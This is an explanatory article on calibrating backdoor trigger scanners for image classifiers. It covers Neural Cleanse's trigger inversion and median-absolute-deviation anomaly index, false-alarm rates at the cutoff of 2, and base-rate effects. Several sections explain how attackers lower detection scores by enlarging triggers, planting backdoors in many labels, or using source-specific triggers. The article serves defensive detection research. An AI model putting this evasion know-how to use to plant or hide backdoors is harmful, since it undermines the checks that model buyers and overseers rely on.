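# Outlier thresholds and clean reference models for calibrating backdoor trigger scanners

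## How a trigger scanner works and why it needs a threshold

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker deliberately trains into a machine-learning model, so that the model assigns inputs containing a certain pattern (the trigger) to a label the attacker chose (the target label). A model with a backdoor is called trojaned, and a model without one is called clean. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack for image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. One of its classifiers read American street signs correctly but identified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it.

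In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues built a similar model for German traffic signs, with 43 classes and 32-by-32-pixel pictures. They stamped a white 4-by-4-pixel square into the bottom right corner of some training pictures, relabelled those pictures as one target class, and trained the model in the ordinary way. The trained model assigned 97.4% of test pictures with the square to the target class, whatever sign they showed. It classified 96.5% of unmarked pictures correctly, compared with 96.8% for a clean model with the same training set-up.

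A buyer who tests such a model on ordinary pictures therefore sees nothing wrong. Gu and colleagues assumed a buyer who pays somebody else to train a model or downloads a finished one, and who accepts it if its accuracy on held-out pictures is high enough. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, give the example of a government agency that buys a trained model with no right to see the training data. The agency does have the model and a small set of clean pictures from every class, which it can collect itself. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a multi-year programme called TrojAI on the same problem. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes trigger inversion as computationally intensive but arguably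 the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions.

### Trigger inversion

In trigger inversion, the scanner picks a label, treats it as the backdoor's target, and uses optimisation to search for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other classes' images to that label. The scanner has no prior information about whether a trigger exists, what it looks like or which label it targets.

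Wang and colleagues write the stamping of a pattern onto a picture as

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Here x is the original picture and Δ is a pattern of colours of the same size. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the picture; where it is 0, the picture stays as it was; in between, the two blend. The scanner then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

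loss(y, f(x')) + λ·|m|

over its clean pictures. The first term measures how far the model's output f(x') is from the chosen label y, and it shrinks as more of the stamped pictures go to that label. The second term is a charge for size. |m| is the sum of all the mask values, known as the L1 norm, and it serves as the trigger norm, the measure of how big the inverted trigger is. A fully opaque square of 4 by 4 pixels has a norm of 16.

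The weight λ controls the trade-off between the two aims. A low λ produces a large pattern that works on nearly every picture, and raising λ makes the pattern more compact but also makes it fail more often. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean pictures change label. This matters because two trigger norms are comparable only if both patterns work about equally well.

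The scanner repeats the search for every label, so a model with 43 labels yields 43 patterns and 43 norms. Running time therefore grows with the number of labels. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, Wang and colleagues' search took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in all.

Why should a backdoor show up in these numbers? Suppose the attacker's trigger T sends any picture to the target label t, and let δ stand for the smallest change that sends all pictures to a given label. Wang and colleagues reason that

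δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other label i

The first half is nearly true by definition, because if the attacker's pattern works, the smallest working pattern cannot be larger than it. The second half is an expectation about how neural networks behave. Reaching a label with no backdoor should take a much bigger change, since the pattern has to overcome what the picture really shows. This is not guaranteed for any particular model, and most false alarms come from cases where it doesn't hold.

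The optimisation also returns a working pattern for every label of every model, clean or not, because overwriting enough of a picture will change any classifier's prediction. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, note that if a sample of some class covers 80% of a picture, the model will very likely predict that class. Finding a working pattern is therefore no evidence of a backdoor, and the scanner's verdict depends entirely on whether the pattern is smaller than a chosen threshold.

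### How small is too small

Wang and colleagues inverted triggers for six trojaned models, four of their own and two from the earlier Trojan Attack. The table lists the norm of each injected trigger and the norm of the pattern the scanner recovered for the target label, with the recovered norm also given as a share of the image's area.

| Trojaned model | Picture size | Injected norm | Recovered norm | Share of picture |
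|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 28 × 28 | 16 | 12.0 | 1.5% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 32 × 32 | 16 | 14.7 | 1.4% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 55 × 47 | 25 | 22.8 | 0.9% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 224 × 224 | 576 | 171.1 | 0.3% |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 224 × 224 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.6% |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 224 × 224 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 1.1% |

No single limit in pixels would work for all six models. A limit of 100 misses the last three, and although a limit of 600 catches them, that is three quarters of a handwritten digit's picture, and a pattern that large would probably turn any digit into any other. Dividing by the area of the picture narrows the range, but the largest share is still more than four times the smallest. The size of the injected trigger isn't a reliable guide either, since in the Trojan Attack models the recovered pattern was less than a sixth the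 size of the original.

The threshold also has to account for clean models. In TrojAI's second round of models, the injected polygon-shaped triggers covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner has to treat patterns as large as 3,200 pixels as suspicious to find the largest triggers. When Liu and colleagues set that maximum for ABS, another scanner that inverts triggers, it could flag more than 400 of the 552 clean models. The patterns it found were natural triggers, small patterns that act as triggers in a clean model, often because they carry features of the target class.

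A better optimiser would not remove the difficulty. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, reports that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. One such assumption is that the trigger is unusually small, and a threshold sets how small it must be for the scanner to report a backdoor.

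For each class, some scanners instead measure the size of a perturbation added to the whole picture, and others measure the greatest confidence the model can reach for that class. Yang and colleagues point out that these methods all compute one statistic per class and report a backdoor when one class's statistic is far enough from the rest.

### A suspicious label and a trojaned model

A scanner identifies which label, if any, looks like the target of a backdoor, and decides whether the model as a whole is trojaned. It usually classifies the model as trojaned if at least one label is suspicious. The error rates for labels and for whole models can differ a good deal.

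In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the scanner flagged all six trojaned models and none of their clean counterparts. It was less accurate at identifying which labels had backdoors. In the YouTube Face model it flagged the true target label along with 23 labels that had no backdoor, and in Trojan Square it flagged one extra label. Wang and colleagues consider this harmless. They argue that the extra labels are easier to attack than the rest, so the warning is useful, and that their repair methods patch every vulnerable label anyway.

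That reply is fair when the model is already trojaned, because the extra flags don't change the overall verdict. It doesn't hold for a clean model, where one wrongly flagged label is enough for the scanner to classify the whole model as trojaned. A model with more classes has more labels that could be wrongly flagged.

### Error rates and AUC

A scanner's true-positive rate is the share of trojaned models it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean models it flags. Both depend on the cutoff, the score beyond which the scanner flags a label or a model as suspicious. A looser cutoff raises both rates.

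Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), a single number that does not depend on the cutoff. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the cutoff moves. The AUC is the probability that a random trojaned model scores higher than a random clean one, where a higher score means more suspicious, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of the same mathematics in medical testing, describes the AUC as a summary of the entire curve, independent of any one cutoff.

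This makes the AUC useful for comparing scanners but of little help in running one. Suppose three clean models score 1.2, 1.8 and 2.6, and three trojaned ones score 3.1, 3.4 and 3.9. The AUC is 1, and a cutoff of 3 separates the two groups. In another collection, perhaps with a different network design, every score might be higher by 1. The AUC would still be 1 because the ranking is the same, but a cutoff of 3 would now flag a clean model that scores 3.6.

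Such a shift occurred in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which scans language models by examining their weights directly. It sets its threshold at the largest score among held-out clean models. Two other clean models, trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, scored 1.05 and 1.06 times that threshold. Rescaling the weight changes before comparing them removed both false alarms, but discovering the problem required testing models from outside the original training recipe.

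A high AUC can also hide errors among the highest-scoring models, where they matter most. If 5% of clean models score above every trojaned model and the other 95% score below every trojaned model, the scanner's AUC is 0.95. Yet any cutoff low enough to catch even one trojaned model flags at least 5% of the clean ones.

The TrojAI programme at first graded detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong probabilities. Reese and colleagues report that the early detectors were reasonably accurate, often correct at a probability threshold of 0.5, but that their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Teams spent significant time adjusting their outputs and learned to clip extreme values. The programme then moved to AUC as its main measure, partly to avoid the calibration issue. AUC was a sensible way to compare detection methods, but a good AUC from those rounds does not show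 where a user should set the threshold.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) warns of a related mistake, in which researchers sometimes choose the best cutoff from the curve for their test data and report the error rates at that cutoff. A user without labelled test data cannot find the same cutoff and may get much worse results. The paper recommends setting the threshold on separate validation data.

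### The base rate

Even when the error rates are known and stable, how far to trust an alarm also depends on how common trojaned models are among those the scanner examines.

Suppose a repository holds 1,000 models, of which 10 are trojaned, and a scanner catches 90% of trojaned models and flags 5% of clean ones. It flags 9 trojaned models and 49 or 50 of the 990 clean ones, so 9 of about 58 alarms are correct. Someone who rejects every flagged model throws away more than five clean models for each trojaned one.

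In general, if π is the share of models that are trojaned,

share of alarms that are right = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. In the example this comes to about 15%. Catching all 10 trojaned models instead of 9 would lift it only to 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would lift it to about 65%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about systems that watch computers for break-ins, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in their performance. Axelsson also expected that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms will soon ignore all alarms. Arp and colleagues give a similar example, in which a detector that seems excellent, with a 99% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate, raises 100 false alarms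 for every 99 correct ones when there is one attack for every 100 harmless cases.

Benchmarks tend to hide this effect because they contain so many trojaned models. About half the models in TrojAI's second round were poisoned. On 500 trojaned and 500 clean models, the same scanner would raise 475 alarms, of which 450 (95%) would be correct. The figure of 10 in 1,000 was assumed for the arithmetic, but a buyer who thinks trojaned models are rare should care more about the false-positive rate than about the last few percentage points of detection rate.

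### Where a threshold can come from

A scanner can set its threshold using the model's other classes, flagging a label whose trigger norm is far below the rest. Wang and colleagues do this with an anomaly index that measures distance from the median norm. The scanner can also use clean reference models, which are known or assumed to have no backdoor, so they indicate roughly how small a trigger gets when nobody has planted one. A third option is a labelled collection of clean and trojaned models. The defender can use the collection to set a cutoff, as *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) suggests for classifiers built on the image-and-text model CLIP, or to train a detector, often making shadow models for the purpose.

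## How the median-absolute-deviation anomaly index is computed

Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues, introduced an anomaly index that measures how far a label's trigger norm lies below the median for the same model, relative to how much the norms vary. A value above 2 counts as suspicious. The scanner needs no other model, which suits a buyer with one model and a few clean pictures, but whether it flags a label depends on the norms of all the other labels.

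### Making the norms comparable

To keep the norms comparable, the search adjusts λ, the weight on mask size, until each pattern is about as small as the 99% success requirement allows. In *visualizer.py* (Wang, 2018), which runs the search, λ starts at zero, so the program first looks for a working pattern of any size. Once a pattern has succeeded on at least 99% of pictures for 10 steps in a row, the program sets λ to a positive value. It then multiplies λ by 1.5 after every 10 consecutive steps at or above 99%, which shrinks the mask, and divides λ by about 1.84 after 10 consecutive steps below 99%, which lets the mask grow again. Throughout, it keeps a copy of the smallest mask that has reached 99%. The search ends early once λ has moved both up and down and the smallest mask has shrunk by no more than 1% per step for 20 steps. trojanvision's *model_inspection*, a later reimplementation,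 has the same default values for the success rate, the multiplier and the 10-step wait.

The norm is therefore the size of the smallest pattern the search found, and a smaller one may exist. If no mask reaches 99% for some label, the program saves the last mask it tried, and that norm isn't really comparable with those of the other labels. The exact threshold seems to matter little, since Wang and colleagues found that detection was not sensitive to it.

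### From norms to an index

Let M be the median of a model's trigger norms. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the norms from M:

MAD = median of |norm(i) − M| over all labels i

The anomaly index of a label is then

index(i) = (M − norm(i)) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Wang and colleagues use the absolute distance from the median, so a label whose norm is far above the median also gets a high index. They ignore labels above the median because a large norm only means that the label is hard to reach. Keeping the sign, as in the formula above, has the same effect.

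An invented model has ten labels, and the two middle norms are 49 and 51, so the median is 50. The distances from 50, in increasing order, are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 8, 8, 11 and 30, and their median is 5. The denominator is 1.4826 × 5, or about 7.41.

| Label | Norm | Distance from 50 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 42 | 8 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 45 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 47 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 49 | 1 | 0.13 |
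| 6 | 51 | 1 | −0.13 |
| 7 | 53 | 3 | −0.40 |
| 8 | 55 | 5 | −0.67 |
| 9 | 58 | 8 | −1.08 |
| 10 | 61 | 11 | −1.48 |

The scanner flags only label 1. In this model, a cutoff of 2 corresponds to a norm of 50 − 2 × 7.41, or about 35, so the scanner would flag any label with a norm below that. The same cutoff corresponds to a different norm in another model, so the index doesn't need a fixed limit in pixels.

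### Why the median

A test based on the mean and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread, which squares each distance from the mean) can partly hide an extreme norm, because that norm is included in the calculation and shifts both values. Without label 1, the other nine norms have a standard deviation of 6.2. Including label 1 raises it to 11.5, so label 1 lies only 2.45 standard deviations below the mean.

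A second backdoor makes the problem worse. If label 2's norm is changed from 42 to 20, two labels have small triggers. The mean falls to 45.9 and the standard deviation rises to 14.5, which puts both labels 1.79 standard deviations below the mean. A test with a cutoff of 2 would now miss both. The median is still 50 and the MAD is still 5, so the anomaly index is 4.05 for each.

### The constant 1.4826

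The constant, 1.4826, turns the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, and dividing 1 by 0.6745 gives 1.4826. *Normalized Median Absolute Deviation*, a web page on the statistic, checks this by drawing 100 million random values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which gives a MAD of 0.6745. If a model's norms followed a bell curve, an index of 2 would mean a norm roughly two standard deviations below the centre.

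Trigger norms don't exactly follow a normal distribution. They cannot be negative, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the distribution is asymmetric, citing later statistical work in which the MAD also works for asymmetric data. The MAD still measures spread in such data, but it pools the distances on both sides of the median, so a few labels that are very hard to reach can help hide one that is very easy to reach. If the upper half of the norms in the ten-label model were 51, 60, 75, 90 and 110, the median would stay at 50 but the MAD would rise to 9, and label 1's index would drop from 4.05 to 2.25 although none of the small norms had changed.

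### The cutoff of 2

Wang and colleagues justify the cutoff by saying that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. The figure comes from the normal distribution, where about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. The 95% applies to a single value, but a scanner checks every label of a model. It also isn't the probability that a label has a backdoor, which depends on how common backdoors are.

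Other users of the MAD set stricter cutoffs. The documentation of mathematical, a Python library, repeats a recommendation to use 2.5 by default and states that researchers should justify whatever threshold they choose. netneurotools, a neuroscience toolkit, defaults to 3.5, a value from a 1993 handbook on outliers by Iglewicz and Hoaglin. Label 1 in the example would exceed all of these cutoffs, but a label with an index of 2.3 would be suspicious only under the least strict convention.

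### One score for the whole model

So far each label has its own index. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, reproduced the scanner from its published code and give the formula for a single score per model:

model's index = (M − smallest norm) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The model's score is the anomaly index of the label with the smallest norm. Wang and colleagues plot the same quantity when they compare trojaned models with clean ones. This score is enough for a yes-or-no verdict, because if that label's index is below the cutoff, every other label's index is too.

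The score doesn't show how many labels the scanner flagged. A model with one label at 4 gets the same score as a model with one label at 4 and twenty more between 2 and 4. Scores are also hard to compare between models with different numbers of classes, because the smallest of 1,283 norms will usually lie further from the median than the smallest of ten, even if neither model has a backdoor.

### An upper limit on the index

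Because a norm cannot fall below zero, M − norm(i) can never be larger than M. It follows that

index(i) ≤ M / (1.4826 × MAD)

An index above 2 is possible only if the MAD is less than about 34% of the median, or 1 / (2 × 1.4826). If a model's norms vary more than that, the scanner cannot flag any label, however small its trigger.

A second invented model has norms of 20, 25, 32, 40, 48, 52, 62, 75, 88 and 100. The median is again 50 and the smallest norm 20, but the MAD is 21.5, so the first label's index is 0.94, and no label could have an index above about 1.6. Even if changing a single pixel were enough to make the model assign every picture to the first label, that label's norm of 1 would give an index of only 1.54.

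The reverse happens when the norms are close together. A third model has norms of 44, 48, 49, 49, 50, 50, 51, 51, 52 and 53.

| Invented model | Smallest norm | Median | MAD | Index of smallest | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate spread | 20 | 50 | 5 | 4.05 | 6.7 |
| Wide spread | 20 | 50 | 21.5 | 0.94 | 1.6 |
| Narrow spread | 44 | 50 | 1 | 4.05 | 33.7 |

A norm 12% below the median in the narrow model has the same index as a norm 60% below it in the moderate one. The index therefore measures how isolated a norm is from the others, not whether the pattern is small in absolute terms. Users cannot tell these two cases apart from the index alone, so it makes sense to look at the norms as well.

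### Models with two or three classes

Qiu and colleagues prove that the index is useless for a classifier with two classes. Let the norms be a and b, with a smaller than b. The median is halfway between them, so both lie (b − a)/2 from it, and the MAD is (b − a)/2 as well. The index of the smaller norm is

((b − a)/2) / (1.4826 × (b − a)/2) = 1 / 1.4826 ≈ 0.67

For a model with two classes, the norms cancel out of the index. A model with norms of 1 and 500 scores 0.67, and so does one with norms of 49 and 50. A scanner with a cutoff of 2 therefore labels every two-class model clean, so it can't detect backdoors in many practical classifiers, such as those that sort medical scans into diseased and healthy.

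Three classes are enough for the index to vary, but with so few, a slightly different result from one search could reverse the verdict. When the smallest norm is farthest from the median, the MAD is the gap between the other two. Norms of 44, 50 and 52 have a MAD of 2 and give an index of 2.02, which the scanner would flag. Norms of 20, 40 and 60 give 0.67.

### The 2019 results

Wang and colleagues computed the index for the six trojaned models introduced earlier and for their clean counterparts. All the trojaned models scored above 3, and all the clean ones scored below 2. In each trojaned model, the target label's norm was well below that of any other label. The separation also held when they ran the search on half of the test pictures instead of the training pictures, which is closer to what a buyer could do. They also replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels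 in four of the models, and the scanner detected the backdoor in all four.

These results showed that the method could work, but they provide little evidence about how often it raises false alarms. The two models from the earlier Trojan Attack derive from the same face-recognition model, so there were only five different clean models. No false alarms in five trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-positive rate as high as 45%. Because no model scored between 2 and 3, the results give no reason to prefer a cutoff of 2 to one of 2.5 or 3.

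The scanner wrongly flagged 23 clean labels in the trojaned YouTube Face model. These are 1.8% of the model's clean labels, close to the share of a normal distribution that lies more than two standard deviations below the mean. But no label in the clean YouTube Face model had an anomaly index above 2. The norms differed in some way between the two models, and a single pair can't establish whether the backdoor caused the difference.

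Wang and colleagues consider such flags harmless partly because a user can repair the labels with little effort. To patch a label, they take a tenth of the original training pictures, stamp the recovered pattern onto a fifth of those, keep the correct labels and train the model on the whole sample for one pass, so that it learns to ignore the pattern. Patching the wrongly flagged labels in YouTube Face and Trojan Square reduced accuracy by less than 1%. That is a good reason for someone who intends to keep the model to patch every label the scanner flags. A buyer without training pictures would need a substitute, and one who rejects flagged models doesn't benefit from easy repairs.

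Some of these scores come from partial scans, because a full scan of the largest models, with 2,622 labels, could take up to 17 days. For the Trojan Attack models and their clean counterpart, Wang and colleagues stopped every search after a few steps, then completed it only for the labels that looked most promising and for a random set used to estimate the MAD.

On YouTube Face, the shortcut completed the search for only the 100 labels with the smallest norms and 100 random ones, and took 1.3 hours instead of the full scan's 5.2. The model's index was almost the same (3.92 compared with 3.91), but the number of wrongly flagged labels fell from 23 to 9. The score of a real target label thus seems more stable than the number of clean labels that cross the cutoff.

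### Larger triggers and more target labels

An attacker can lower the index by making the trigger larger or by planting more backdoors. Wang and colleagues measured how large the trigger could be, and how many backdoors could be planted, before the scanner stopped detecting the backdoor.

| Model | Labels | Largest trigger detected, as share of picture | Most target labels detected |
|---|---|---|---|
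| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 18% | 3 (30%) |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 19% | 8 (19%) |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | not given | 24 (37%) |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 39% | 375 (29%) |

To test trigger size, they enlarged the white square in GTSRB from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, and the recovered pattern grew with it. Beyond 14 by 14 pixels, the pattern's norm was no longer distinguishable from those of the clean labels, and the index fell below 2. They attribute the limit to the norms of the clean labels, which tend to be larger when a model has more classes. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, though, since GTSRB has four times as many labels as MNIST and almost the same limit. A square that covers a fifth of a picture is easy to notice, so this limit may be acceptable where somebody looks at the inputs.

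Planting more backdoors is a more serious problem because each trigger can stay small. In the ten-label example, the index is 4.05 when one or two labels have a norm of 20. Lowering a third label to 20 widens the MAD and reduces the index to 3.11, and lowering a fourth reduces it to 2.13. With five labels at 20, the median also falls, to 35.5, and the index is 0.67. The median resists extreme values only while they are a minority, and even a sizeable minority weakens the test.

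In GTSRB, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels had a backdoor. The search still recovered the right pattern for every target label, and every target label had a smaller norm than any clean one, but the outlier test failed. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that most labels are clean, reasoning that an attacker who wants to stay hidden won't plant many backdoors. But they also found that MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig models could hold a separate trigger for every label with no loss of accuracy, which would leave no clean label for comparison.

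In this case, they advise inspecting the recovered patterns by eye or patching all the labels without waiting for a detection result. When they patched every label in a GTSRB model with a backdoor for each one, the triggers' average success rate fell to 2.83%.

Planting several triggers for the same label mainly makes repair harder. Wang and colleagues gave one GTSRB label nine triggers, each a white square in a different position. One run of the scanner found and patched only one of them, and it took three rounds of scanning and patching to bring all nine below a 5% success rate. Detection is less affected because one small pattern is enough to give the label a small norm.

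The index can also miss a backdoor that works only on pictures from certain classes, because the search looks for one pattern that works on pictures from all classes except the target. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest inverting a trigger for every pair of source and target labels and applying the same test to the norms of these triggers. This succeeded on an MNIST model with one such backdoor, but it multiplies the computing time by the number of labels.

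### Deeper networks

The networks in the 2019 experiments had at most 16 layers. Qiu and colleagues repeated the test on four network designs with 19 to 152 layers. For each design, they trained one clean and one trojaned model on GTSRB and another such pair on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes and dogs. The trigger covered 3.5% of the picture and worked more than 99% of the time, which is well within the range the scanner should detect.

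At a cutoff of 2, the index separated the clean model from the trojaned one in only one of the eight pairs, the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. Both models scored above 2 in two GTSRB pairs, with 19 and 101 layers, and neither reached 2 in the other five pairs. The scanner therefore caught three of the eight trojaned models and wrongly flagged two of the eight clean ones. The score difference between clean and trojaned models also tended to shrink as the networks got deeper.

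Qiu and colleagues suspect that deeper networks rely on more abstract features, making the trigger harder for the search to recover. If so, a different cutoff would not solve the problem, because the target label's norm would already be too large when it entered the formula. The experiment has only one pair for each combination, so chance differences between training runs, rather than depth, could account for the results. Search settings that suited smaller networks may also explain some of the failures. The experiment is still a larger test on clean models than the original one, and its results are much worse.

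## How often a cutoff of 2 flags a clean model

Qiu and colleagues found two false alarms among eight clean models, a rate of 25%, which is far higher than the cutoff of 2 seems to imply. In describing the method, they write that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be backdoored. Wang and colleagues write that an index above 3, which all six of their trojaned models had, indicates a more than 99.7% probability of infection.

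Both percentages, like the original 95%, apply to a single value from a normal distribution, but a scanner's result depends on the smallest of the model's norms.

### The smallest of many norms

In a normal distribution, about 4.6% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, half of them on each side. The scanner ignores large norms, so a single label of a clean model has only a 2.3% chance of a false flag. But the model passes only if every label does. If it has K labels and their norms are independent of one another,

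chance of at least one flag = 1 − (1 − 0.023)^K

To keep this chance at 5%, the Šidák correction limits each label's chance of a flag to 1 − 0.95^(1/K), which can be converted into a cutoff using the normal distribution. The table gives the results for four of the datasets from the 2019 experiments.

| Dataset | Labels | Chance that a clean model has a flagged label | Expected number of flagged labels | Cutoff that keeps the chance at 5% |
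|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 21% | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 63% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| PubFig | 65 | 78% | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | nearly 100% | 29 | 3.9 |

The right cutoff rises slowly with the number of labels, by about 50% between 10 labels and 1,283. Other software uses stricter cutoffs of 2.5 and 3.5, which would suit models with about 8 and 220 labels, respectively. A cutoff of 2 keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5% only for a model with two labels, where the scanner never raises an alarm because the index is always 0.67.

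Raising the cutoff also makes the scanner miss some trojaned models. The trojaned YouTube Face model had an index of 3.91 in the full scan, just below the corrected cutoff of 3.94 for 1,283 labels, so the scanner would have missed it.

### Skewed norms and an uncertain spread

The calculation assumes that the norms follow a normal distribution whose centre and spread are known. These assumptions can be badly wrong. Under them, the clean YouTube Face model should have had about 29 flagged labels, but it had none, an outcome with a probability of less than one in a trillion.

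Skewed norms could explain the clean model's result. Very large norms increase the MAD, so a label must have a very small norm to reach the cutoff, and few clean labels do.

Suppose the median norm is 50 and the logarithms of the norms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. Half the norms lie between about 41 and 61, so the skew is mild. The MAD is about 10, so an index of 2 corresponds to a norm of about 20. Only 0.13% of norms are that small, compared with 2.3% in a normal distribution. A clean model with 43 labels would have a 6% chance of a false alarm, compared with 63% under a normal distribution, and one with 1,283 labels would average fewer than two flagged labels.

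The MAD also varies by chance, which matters most when a model has few labels. For normal data, its standard error after scaling by 1.4826 is roughly 37% of the true standard deviation with 10 labels, 18% with 43 and 3% with 1,283. If a ten-label model's MAD is a third too small, the cutoff of 2 lies only 1.33 standard deviations below the centre, and the chance of a false alarm rises from 21% to 62%. The chance falls to 4% if the MAD is a third too large. Because the increase is larger than the decrease, chance variation in the MAD tends to add false alarms.

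Skewness and chance variation in the MAD therefore push the rate in opposite directions, by amounts that depend on the model. The norms also may not be independent, since they all come from one network and one set of pictures. The percentages in the table are a useful warning about models with many labels, but the actual rate can only be measured by testing clean models.

### Tests on clean models

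All five clean models in the 2019 study passed, but that result is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 45%, since at that rate all five would still pass about 5% of the time (0.55^5). By the same standard, showing that the rate is under 5% would take 59 clean models in a row without a false alarm.

For a larger test in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019), Xiang, Miller and Kesidis trained 25 clean CIFAR-10 models that differed only through the randomness of training. They ran Neural Cleanse on each model with 100 clean pictures per class and the usual cutoff of 2. They required each pattern to change the label of 80% of pictures, instead of the 99% used in the original method, and left out any class for which the search could not reach that rate.

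With the L1 norm and a size weight of 1.5, the scanner flagged 4 of the 25 clean models (16%). Lowering the weight to 1.0 raised this to 6 models (24%), and using the L2 norm, which squares the values before adding them, raised it to 7 (28%). When each pattern had to change the label of only half the pictures, the scanner flagged one model (4%). The models and the cutoff were the same each time, so the false-positive rate depends a good deal on how the search defines and measures a trigger.

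Xiang and colleagues also compared the clean models' scores with those of 25 trojaned models whose backdoor worked on pictures from only one class. The scores overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate the two groups. Such backdoors are a known weak point of Neural Cleanse. When the backdoor worked on pictures from all the other classes, three of the four versions detected every trojaned model.

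Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) report a much higher rate for traffic signs in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*. They trained ten clean GTSRB models with MobileNet, a compact network design for phones, and the scanner flagged six of them at a cutoff of 2. An unlucky trigger search is a less likely explanation, because they repeated each search three times from different starting points and kept the smallest pattern. They present this result as an example of the very high rates that the cutoff sometimes produces, so it may be worse than the typical case. They considered the choice of threshold somewhat arbitrary and reported AUC for the rest of their comparisons.

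The table lists the tests that used a cutoff of 2. For the 25 CIFAR-10 models, it shows the version that used the L1 norm and a weight of 1.5.

| Test | Data | Labels | Clean models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Digits, signs and faces | 10 to 2,622 | 5 | 0 |
| Xiang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 25 | 4 |
| Qiu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Qiu and colleagues | GTSRB | 43 | 4 | 2 |
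| Tian and colleagues | GTSRB | 43 | 10 | 6 |

Adding the clean digit and traffic-sign models from 2019 brings the totals to 4 false alarms among 30 ten-label models (13%) and 8 among 15 GTSRB models (53%). The simple calculation gives 21% and 63%, and with so few models, both observed rates are compatible with those predictions. The rate is clearly higher for GTSRB, which has more labels. However, the pooled rates are rough because the networks and search settings differed between the tests. The only models with more than a thousand labels are the two clean face-recognition models from 2019, and neither fits the prediction.

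Later studies still use the cutoff. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) applies it as the standard test for a suspicious class. *CLIP-Inspector* concludes that Neural Cleanse does not distinguish clean from trojaned versions of CLIP, but it reports average mask sizes, which don't show how many clean models would exceed 2.

*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) counts false alarms for a detector with a different rule, which names a class only if two separately produced groups of candidates both contain it. The detector raised a false alarm on 12 of 48 clean models (25%). False alarms became rarer as the number of classes grew, because two groups are less likely to overlap by chance when there are more classes to choose from. Adding classes therefore doesn't have to increase false alarms if a detector requires two sources of evidence to agree.

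The paper also measured the effect of repairing a model after a false alarm. Repairing the 12 clean models reduced their accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average and by at most 4.7. That is a modest loss for someone who keeps the model, though larger than the loss of less than 1% that Wang and colleagues reported for patching wrongly flagged labels.

### Measuring spread on one side of the median

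One way to deal with skewed norms is to ignore the upper half when measuring spread. *DeepInspect*, by Chen, Fu and colleagues, does this with a variant of the "double" MAD, which treats the two sides of the median separately. Its scanner doesn't need clean images because it reconstructs substitute training data from the model's outputs. It then trains a second network to generate a trigger for every class.

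The outlier test finds the median of the trigger sizes and keeps only the sizes below it. It takes the median of their distances from that first median and multiplies it by 1.4826. A class is suspicious if its trigger size is more than twice this result away from the first median. The paper's wording is ambiguous about which median the distances are measured from, but this is the natural reading.

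In the ten-label example from the previous section, making the large norms larger reduced the smallest label's index from 4.05 to 2.25. The one-sided version stays at 4.05 because it uses only the norms below the median, which are still 20, 42, 45, 47 and 49.

But with the mildly skewed norms described above, the one-sided rule flags 0.45% of clean labels, more than three times as many as the ordinary MAD. For a model with 43 labels, this raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 6% to 18%. The rule also estimates the spread from half as many values, so the estimate is less certain when there are only ten classes.

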